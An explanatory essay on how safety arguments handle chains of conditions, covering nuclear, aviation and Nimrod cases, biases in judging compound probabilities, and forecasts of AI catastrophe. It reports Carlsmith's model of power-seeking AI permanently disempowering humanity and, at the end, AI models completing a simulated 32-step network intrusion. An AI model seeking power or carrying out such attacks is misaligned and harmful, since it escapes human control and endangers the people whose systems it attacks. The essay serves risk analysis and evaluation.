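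Regulators knew early on that the rules did not fully address failures with a shared cause. The NRC's general design criteria list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still need work. In February 1983, two circuit breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open. Poor maintenance had affected both. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later.

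The NRC made rules for some combinations of failures that the criterion had let designers leave out. In 1984 it required extra equipment in case automatic shutdown fails, and in 1988 it required plants to be able to cope with losing all alternating-current power. The NRC may rely more on numbers in future. An executive order of May 2025 directs it to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for reactor safety assessments where feasible, and it is revising its regulations in response.

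### "Extremely improbable" failures in aircraft

European regulators have long required that a catastrophic failure of a large passenger aircraft's systems be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration wrote the second requirement into the equivalent American rule in 2024.

The rule doesn't put a number on "extremely improbable", but official guidance sets it at about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore set a target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them. The figure of 100 was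 arbitrary, but dividing by it took account of the number of pathways, which the American limits for uranium plants don't do.

The best argument for the ban is that no manufacturer can test for one failure in a billion hours. Even if engineers calculate that a part will fail only once in 10 billion hours, they must still provide for its failure. Under the 2024 rule, if two failures together would be catastrophic and one could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show, among other things, that the probability of the hidden failure being present is at most 1 in 1,000.

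Manufacturers also have to decide which failures are catastrophic, and Boeing got this wrong with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds, so the ban on single failures did not apply. A crash seemed to require both a false activation and a crew that failed to react, but the same faulty sensor set off several other warnings, which made it harder for the crew to work out what was happening. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

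### Practical elimination

Under the reactor design standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designers must demonstrate the "practical elimination" of any sequence of events that could lead to a large release of radioactive material, or to a release too early for people nearby to be protected. They can show that the conditions for it are physically impossible, or that they are extremely unlikely "with a high level of confidence". The standard doesn't set a numerical limit, and the IAEA advises against relying on a low calculated probability alone. Confidence matters because an estimate of one in 10 million is of little use if the true figure could easily be 1,000 times higher.

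Physical impossibility is the stronger argument because it holds whether or not the failures are dependent, but designers have to show that a condition necessary for the accident is impossible on every pathway. A hydrogen explosion needs oxygen, for example, so operators of boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima Daiichi filled the containment vessels with nitrogen. In 2011, hydrogen from the damaged reactors leaked out of the containment into the surrounding buildings, which held ordinary air rather than nitrogen, and three of the buildings exploded.

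### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led an independent inquiry into the accident, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The fuel and the pipe were in the same small compartment next to a fuel tank. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, though a leaking coupling remained a realistic possibility. The fuel probably reached the pipe through a gap between two types of insulation, according to a Ministry of Defence statement carried by WiredGov (2007).

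BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, in which they graded an explosion in this compartment "improbable". Army Technology reported that George Baber, the head of the project team, later said the grade should have been higher, which would have led to further action. He also called it a fundamental design flaw to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

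A fire needed fuel in the compartment and something to ignite it, and neither was rare. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the aircraft had more than 400 fuel couplings, and its maintainers tolerated leaks, relied on eliminating sources of ignition and did not analyse leak trends. But the pipe was a source of ignition whenever it carried hot air. Estimating how likely a fire was once fuel had entered the compartment would have required looking at the pipe and its insulation.

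The conditions were not clearly independent either. Investigators thought a hot-air leak might have damaged the fuel system's seals, though they considered this less likely. In that case, a single fault would have released the fuel and provided the heat. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave concluded that this should have been a warning.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of his inquiry, harshly criticised the safety case. Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, which covered this compartment, was wrongly rated "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave attributed such errors to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which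 turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise.

If such fires occur at random at a constant rate, thirty years without one shows with 95% confidence only that the fleet would average fewer than about one every ten years. The record is also weak evidence about an aircraft whose use has changed. The RAF added in-flight refuelling in 1982, more than a decade after the Nimrod entered service, and the fleet later flew heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan as its parts aged.

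Haddon-Cave also objected that engineers who have to argue that an aircraft is safe tend to look for support for that conclusion, so he suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases". Requiring a numerical probability would not have solved this problem by itself, because a team that believed fires were improbable would have written down a low one.

### When words were enough

Double contingency usually involves two conditions, which keeps the argument about independence manageable. An analyst can examine a leaking column and a cracked basin and explain why nothing credible would damage both. Two failures form only one group that might share a cause, but four form 11 groups of two or more, and ten form 1,013, which is too many for anyone to examine this way.

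Criticality also has a known physical mechanism that depends on a short list of quantities. An analyst can ask how each one might change and by how much, which gives a reviewer a way to search for missing pathways. The pilots' reaction in the Boeing argument was much less predictable, and the sensor calculation gave no information about it.

Verbal claims in these industries also have to stay true after the regulator accepts them. Under the rule in the eCFR, an operator must designate every control it needs for compliance as an "item relied on for safety" and keep it available and reliable, so inspectors know what to check. If a designated control fails, the operator must repair it and may also have to reconsider the claim that its failure was unlikely.

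Operating experience is most useful for judging the individual conditions. Workers at a plant that handles thousands of batches will see some leaks and loading errors, and can count them long before two of them coincide. The Nimrod's operators had years of leaks to count, but those involved gave more weight to the fact that no fire had occurred.

Accident records are a rougher test of the whole approach. Plants that process nuclear material are known to have had 22 criticality accidents between 1953 and 1999, seven of them in the United States. The worldwide rate fell from about one a year around 1960 to about one a decade, and the last American accident was in 1978. Double contingency probably contributed to the decline, but so did better vessels and alarms, and the accident record isn't enough to separate their effects.

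Even a good verbal argument of this kind supports only the conclusion that a design meets the standard. A reviewer cannot use it to tell whether the yearly risk is below 0.1%, or which of two acceptable plants is safer. The argument also covers only accidents, including those that follow from carelessness or shortcuts. The NRC has separate security rules to protect against people who want to cause harm.

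## How people misjudge chains of conditions

When a safety argument gives no probability for a combination of conditions, readers have to judge it by intuition. Psychologists have been testing that intuition since the 1950s. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will. But forecasters who estimate a probability for each step and multiply them often get a probability for the whole chain that is far too low.

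### Bets on marbles

For *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets such as these:

- Draw one marble from a bag in which half are red. The bet pays if it is red, a 50% chance.
- Draw seven times from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time. The bet pays if all seven are red, a chance of 0.9⁷, or 48%.
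- Draw seven times from a bag in which 10% are red. The bet pays if at least one is red, a chance of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, which is the reverse of how likely the three are. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its parts. They start from 90% and don't go low enough for seven reds in a row, or start from 10% and don't go high enough for at least one red in seven.

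People tend to overestimate the chance that many likely conditions will all hold, so they put too much trust in a machine that works only if all of its many reliable parts work. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen, so they underrate accidents with many possible causes, such as core damage in a plant with thousands of unlikely pathways to it.

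### Details that make an event seem likelier

A combination can't be more probable than any one of its conditions, which is the upper Fréchet bound again. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break even this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

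Experts did no better in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, for example after a blood clot in the lung. Such patients often have shortness of breath but rarely have partial paralysis. Across five such problems, 91% of answers ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

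The test closest to a safety argument involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average answer was 0.47%. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, and they rated the two events together more than three times as likely as the first group rated the suspension alone. Neither group saw the other's question, just as readers of a safety case usually see only one version of a scenario.

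Tversky and Kahneman explained the results by saying that people judge how well an outcome fits a picture or a cause and use that impression as a probability. When they described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. They warned that they had designed their problems to produce the error, so their percentages don't show how common it is in everyday life.

### The dispute over wording

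Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought many of these people had understood the question differently rather than reasoned badly. "Probable" can also mean plausible or credible, and a feminist bank teller is a more plausible description of Linda. For *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to someone who didn't know it. Only seven of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical.

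Twenty other students estimated how many women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers. None of them estimated more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Across the studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked statements by probability and 17% when they estimated numbers of people. The two reviewers thought that somewhat less than half of this gap came from estimating instead of ranking.

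Tversky and Kahneman had themselves noticed the effect of counting. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When the question instead asked how many of 100 men fit each description, 25% made the error. The rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

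Hertwig and Kahneman later designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, to test whether people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group. The results, published in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), did not fully settle the argument. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, and found no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explains it.

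Wording probably accounts for a good part of the Linda result. It poorly explains the mistake the forecasters made, since they chose percentages from a scale and had no reason to think anyone wanted a plausible story. Their mistake also matters more in risk assessment, where a detailed account of one attack can seem more likely than an attack of any kind.

### Missing branches and longer lists

A fault tree should protect people from these mistakes by setting out all the ways a system can fail. But readers then have to notice if something is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree of reasons why a car won't start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. Other people saw the same tree with three branches removed. The average answers were:

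| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Starting system | 20 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Ignition system | 14 | not shown |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 |
| Vandalism | 5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

People who saw the shortened tree should have put about 47 failures under "all other problems", because that category now included the three missing causes. They put 14 there and spread most of the rest among the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing causes far too little weight. The experiment suggests that a reviewer is unlikely to notice a missing pathway just by reading the list, even one they would have rated as important if it had been listed.

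Splitting a cause into several raises the total probability people assign to it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but other students' separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

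Tversky and Koehler proposed that people compare the support, s, that they can think of for each description of what might happen:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

People usually see less support for an event described in general terms than for its separate parts added together, because naming the parts brings to mind evidence that the general description did not. Naming the parts doesn't always make people more accurate. When specific causes of death were listed, people's estimate for natural causes moved closer to the true figure of about 92%, but their estimate for unnatural causes moved further from the true figure of 8%.

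An author can therefore change how risky a system seems without adding any evidence. A longer list of ways to misuse an AI system makes misuse seem more likely, and a longer list of ways an attacker might give up makes it seem less likely. The items on each list are alternatives, so any one of them would be enough. Dividing an event into stages that must all happen usually lowers the estimate of its probability.

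### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for an error in which a forecaster lists the stages an outcome must pass through, assigns each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny probability for the outcome. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, this method can make almost any proposition look unlikely, including events that have happened.

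A forecaster can make several mistakes at once. They may estimate the probability of a later stage as it looks today, rather than as it would look if all the earlier stages had already happened. The second estimate is hard to make, because a world in which four surprising things have happened probably differs from the one the forecaster believes in. They may also include stages that are unnecessary because there is another route to the outcome. And a forecaster who wants a low answer can always add more stages.

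People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Suppose that each stage really has a 95% chance of following from the ones before it, but a cautious forecaster gives each 80%:

| Number of stages | True probability of the outcome | Forecaster's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 86% | 51% |
| Six | 74% | 26% |
| Ten | 60% | 11% |

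Each estimate looks reasonable, but multiplying them across ten stages gives less than a fifth of the correct probability. Accidents often have stages like these. Once the tsunami reached the Fukushima plant, the losses of generators, switchgear and instruments followed closely from one another, so an analyst who gave each a cautious 50% would have badly underestimated the danger.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid under the chain rule. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends estimating by stages after Yudkowsky criticised him for estimating that way the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman had wanted it to work, and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. He argues that listing the steps makes a forecaster think each one through and helps to avoid the common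 error of expecting plans to go smoothly. Yudkowsky offers two examples of the method failing, Kaufman's estimate and one other, and two chosen cases can't show how often it fails.

### Nate Silver's six stages

The other case is from August 2015, when Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire votes, the winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. He thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

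By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four of the six stages. A 50% chance of passing each of the other two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but his chance in prediction markets was 75%. He then won enough delegates to avoid a contested convention, so the sixth stage never took place.

If the first four stages stay at 50% each and the last two have a joint probability of 75% given the first four, the original estimate triples from 1.6% to 4.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because by March traders knew how well Trump had done as well as that he had survived.

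*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as saying later that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach the midpoint, 12.5%, the first four stages would have needed an average probability of about 64%, so his estimates for those stages were probably too low as well. A candidate who survives the free-for-all because voters like him is also more likely to survive the scrutiny and the first votes.

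Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Silver makes this point in a review of his forecasts, summarised in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, but he still calls the early ones overconfident. He mainly blames the lack of a statistical model, and says there were too few past elections to justify so low a figure. He raised his estimate slowly as the campaign went on. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his figures as 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January.

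### Two forecasts about AI

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides one kind of AI catastrophe into six conditions. In it, AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity permanently loses control of its future. Each probability is conditional on the ones above it:

| Condition, by 2070 | Probability |
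|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
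| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. People who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy gave their own figures for the same conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad's figures gave a total of 0.00002%, while those of Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77%. These totals imply averages of about 8% and 96% per condition, so a difference of about 12 times on the typical condition became a difference of nearly four million times in the total. Soares also argued that dividing the risk into conditions had helped to keep Carlsmith's estimate low.

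*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, uses the same method on a question about speed. They asked whether, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their probabilities are also conditional on the earlier steps:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI systems to learn faster than humans | 40% |
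| Running a system that matches a human costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

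The obvious objection to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step estimate is that it is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. They can reply that they conditioned each step on the ones before it, and that a critic should identify which probability is wrong. They also argue that a total above 10% would need probabilities that feel unreasonably high, but it would need an average of about 79% per step, which is hardly extreme for steps that make one another more likely.

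Such a mistake is most likely in the steps on robots and chips. By that point in the list, AI already matches human workers, learns faster than they do and costs less than $25 an hour, so companies could use it to design robots and factories. Raising both steps to 85% brings the overall estimate to about 1%. That contradicts the claim in the title, but the estimate is still very low because the first three steps have a joint probability of only 3.8%, and later steps can't raise it. The conclusion depends mostly on those three numbers, especially the 16%.

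Events since then have tested only the first two of Carlsmith's six conditions. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, which supports both, although people can argue about whether any system meets his full definition. Setting both to 100% would raise his total from 5% to 10%. Most of the disagreement is about the other four, which nobody can check yet.

Falling prices make the second forecast's 16% look more doubtful. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but GPT-3.5 was far from being able to do most human work. Robots that can do most physical jobs cheaply are not yet on sale. None of the five kinds of derailment had happened by October 2026, but this is weak evidence because 17 years remain. The original forecast put the chance of avoiding all five at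 38%. If the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, getting through the first three years raises that chance only to 44%.

### Whether uncertainty should lower the product

Carlsmith gave one number for each condition, although he was unsure of all of them. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that accounting for this uncertainty makes the risk look much smaller. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's six conditions that assumed somebody builds human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

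Bates then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. One low answer is enough to make the product small. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the results, which is a kind of average that gives a lot of weight to very small numbers.

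The results do vary as widely as Bates says, but the geometric mean is the wrong summary for someone who wants to know how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a factory has two machines, which injure their operator on 0.1% and 39.9% of days, and a coin toss decides which one a worker uses. The worker's chance of injury on the first day is the ordinary average, 20%. The geometric mean is 2%, a tenth of the actual risk. Geometric averages can be a sensible way to pool different forecasters' opinions, but they are the wrong way to average over possible levels of risk.

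If the factors are unrelated, uncertainty about them doesn't lower the ordinary average of their product, because the average of the products is the product of the averages. If they are related, uncertainty can raise it. For example, someone who expects safe AI to be hard to build may also expect dangerous AI to be hard to stop. Bates drew each answer separately, which broke up such combinations. An analyst dealing with two valves of the same uncertain model has to do the opposite and use the same value for both.

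His survey provides some weak evidence that this matters. He also asked people directly for the probability of catastrophe, and their answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the six averages. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. People may have been too pessimistic when answering directly or too cautious when answering in stages, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 18.7% and 1.6%.

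Bates is more convincing when he says that an average hides useful information. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, research to find out which it is would be very valuable. He suggests studying whether people could contain an AI system that had begun to seek power, because the answer to that question best distinguished his low-risk results from his high-risk ones.

### Which error to expect

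In safety arguments that multiply probabilities, the estimated risk is more likely to be too low than too high. The danger of underestimating is greatest when the list of conditions is long, when one person has chosen all the probabilities, and when the later conditions follow easily from the earlier ones. If the author also wants to show that the system is safe, each extra condition helps their case by lowering the estimate.

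A warning built around one detailed scenario is more likely to overstate the risk, because each added motive or technical detail makes the story more convincing but the exact sequence less probable. A reader who notices this may then wrongly dismiss the danger, even though it could also come about in many less dramatic ways.

Readers of a list of pathways will probably underestimate the total probability, because they give too little weight to pathways missing from the list and to the sum of many small chances. They are likely to make a similar mistake when judging a claim that a system is safe because every step in a long series of reliable steps will go right.

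The bare claim that several unlikely things would have to coincide is harder to classify. If Bar-Hillel's result carries over to rare events, a reader who thinks that each of four conditions has a 10% chance will imagine a joint probability of perhaps a few per cent. If the conditions are independent, the joint probability is 0.01%, so the reader's guess is far too high. But in the earlier example with a well-funded group behind the attack, the true figure was 2%, so the guess would have been much closer than the 0.01% an analyst would get by multiplying.

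## Misuse pathways with many steps and a deliberate attacker

Most of the risk models described so far cover random equipment failures and mistakes by people trying to do their jobs. A deliberate attacker can repeat a failed step, pick the route that looks easiest and wait for a good opportunity. A joint probability that is correct for one random attempt can therefore be far too low for a determined attacker.

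### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. If attackers make 10,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can be high. An author who calls success "very unlikely" therefore has to state whether the claim covers one attempt, one attacker, or a year of use by everyone.

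In most of the earlier examples, analysts who assumed conditions were independent made the risk look too small. Assuming an attacker's attempts are independent can make it look too large, because attempts that fail for a shared reason will keep failing. Suppose 1% of computer networks have a certain weakness. An attempt on one of those works 1% of the time, and an attempt on any other network never works. The average is again one in 10,000. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts on one random network has only about a 1% chance of getting in, because that network probably lacks the weakness. Someone who tries 10,000 different random networks once each has about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker wants a particular victim or will settle for any.

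Retries help even more when an attacker can repeat one step without starting again. If an attack has four steps that each work one time in ten, an attacker who has to start over after every failure will need about 11,000 tries at individual steps, on average, to complete it. An attacker who can repeat just the failed step will need about 40.

Failures can also be costly, since they may use up materials or alert the police. If the tries are independent, the probability of completing all four steps is:

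| What the attacker can do | Probability of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Try each step once | 0.01% |
| Try each step up to 20 times | 60% |
| Try without limit, with a 10% risk of arrest after each failure | 7.7% |
| Try without limit, with a 50% risk of arrest after each failure | 0.11% |

Raising the risk of arrest from 10% to 50% makes the attack about 70 times less likely, although every step is as easy as before. For an AI company, the probability that a safeguard blocks one request is therefore only part of the evidence. It also matters whether the company notices repeated attempts and whether a banned user can open another account.

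### Choosing the easiest route

Attackers tend to concentrate on the pathway they think will work, whereas equipment failures are spread across pathways according to how often each part breaks.

Suppose there are three routes for an attack, with success rates of 30%, 25% and 5%. Attackers who choose at random succeed 20% of the time. If a new safeguard closes the first route and those who would have used it give up, the rate falls to 10%, so the safeguard appears to halve the risk. But attackers who know the success rates would all switch from the first route to the second, so their success rate falls only from 30% to 25%.

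An attacker also benefits from being able to check routes beforehand. If ten routes each have an independent 10% chance of being open, an attacker who picks one blindly has a 10% chance of success, but one who can check all ten has a 65% chance of finding at least one open. A safety argument that examines a single typical route would miss this advantage, even if its 10% figure were correct.

Real attackers don't always know which route is easiest, and a group may stick with methods it has used before. Assuming that the attacker picks the easiest route therefore gives a cautious estimate. Assuming that the attacker picks at random needs evidence, because it treats the attacker as indifferent to success.

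### Who reaches the later steps

People who get through the early steps of an attack are usually more capable than those who fail, so they are also more likely to get through the later ones. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a four-step attack with no retries, and 900 are novices who have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, while the other 100 are skilled and have an 80% chance.

| Step | People who attempt it | People who succeed | Success rate |
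|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 170 | 17% |
| Second | 170 | 73 | 43% |
| Third | 73 | 52 | 71% |
| Fourth | 52 | 41 | 79% |

The steps are equally hard, but the success rate rises from 17% at the first step to 79% at the fourth because most of the novices drop out. A researcher who tested the fourth step on a new random group would measure 17%. Multiplying four such results together would give a completion rate below 1 in 1,000, but the actual rate is 41 in 1,000.

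The hidden shared factor here is skill. Money, patience and access to a laboratory would have the same effect. Researchers can avoid the error by following the same people through every step or by testing each later step only on people who passed the earlier ones.

### The dispute over terrorism risk assessment

Risk analysts have long disagreed about whether probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can be used for attackers at all. The US government created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and national laboratories proposed that it use PRA. For its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, the department built an event tree with 17 steps. Experts supplied probabilities both for what terrorists would choose to do and for whether they would succeed.

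A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and objected that it treated terrorists' choices as random events. The committee wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who respond to defences, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected the assessment's faults.

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the use of PRA for terrorism in 2010. They thought no single method would be enough, but considered expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. An analyst calculates these by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the harm it would do. All such probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and Ezell's group thought terrorism was not fundamentally different from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

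Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that attackers differ fundamentally from other sources of risk because they can learn things and act on them. In some of their examples, the attacker learns the results of the analysis. If experts publish a ranking of five possible attacks and the attacker avoids the two most likely and the two least likely, the attack ranked most likely will never happen. If the attacker instead trusts the ranking and chooses the attack the experts think has the best chance of success, any ranking will seem to predict the attack correctly.

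Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also investigate the targets. In another example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, and recommends protecting plan B's target heavily.

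But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it, and a 40% chance that it won't and they switch to plan A. Heavy protection against plan B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both plans saves 576,000. The conventional recommendation, heavy protection against plan B, is therefore worse, even though both original probabilities were correct.

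In Brown and Cox's example, the research also raises the attacker's chance of success from 60% to 72%, and it deters only attacks that would have failed. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because there is then a 28% chance that neither will work and no attack takes place. That holds only if risk means the probability of any attack, rather than of a successful one.

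The formula also leaves out the attacker's choice of when to attack. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success on a given day reaches some minimum. If each day's chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, an attacker who picks a random day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 90% succeeds 95% of the time, after about ten days on average. The "probability that it succeeds if it occurs" therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait as well as on the defences.

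Records of past attacks can mislead analysts too. Here are Brown and Cox's invented figures for elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with plan A | Successes with plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Plan B works nearly twice as often as plan A for both groups. But the elite attackers have mostly used plan A, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that plan A is about four times as dangerous and strengthen the defences against it. If that pushes the elite attackers towards plan B, their attacks will succeed more often.

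Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely repackaged limitations that his group had already pointed out. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples. Ezell had suggested that intelligence analysts could take terrorists' knowledge into account when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox thought this "may be worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that the analysts don't.

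The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's decisions, for example with a decision tree that includes what the attacker might learn. The chain rule still applies to the steps that follow. Brown and Cox's examples show that a fixed probability for the attacker's choice is hard to defend, because that probability can change when the defender acts on it.

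They recommend listing every set of probabilities that fits what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In their example, the probability of plan A could be 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on what the attacker can find out. This method is similar to probability bounds analysis and has the same drawback, which is that the worst case may be one nobody is planning. It also suggests that a misuse argument most needs ranges of values for the number of attackers and their choice of route, because these will shift as defences change, while the difficulty of a physical task is more stable.

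### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Tests of AI models on cyberattacks provide some of the best data on long chains of steps, because testers can repeat the whole chain many times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all of them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

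If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that finishes 30% of its runs would have to pass each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%. A model that finishes 60% of its runs would have to pass each step with probability 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the success rate of the whole attack. A tester who examined only a few steps could easily miss such a change.

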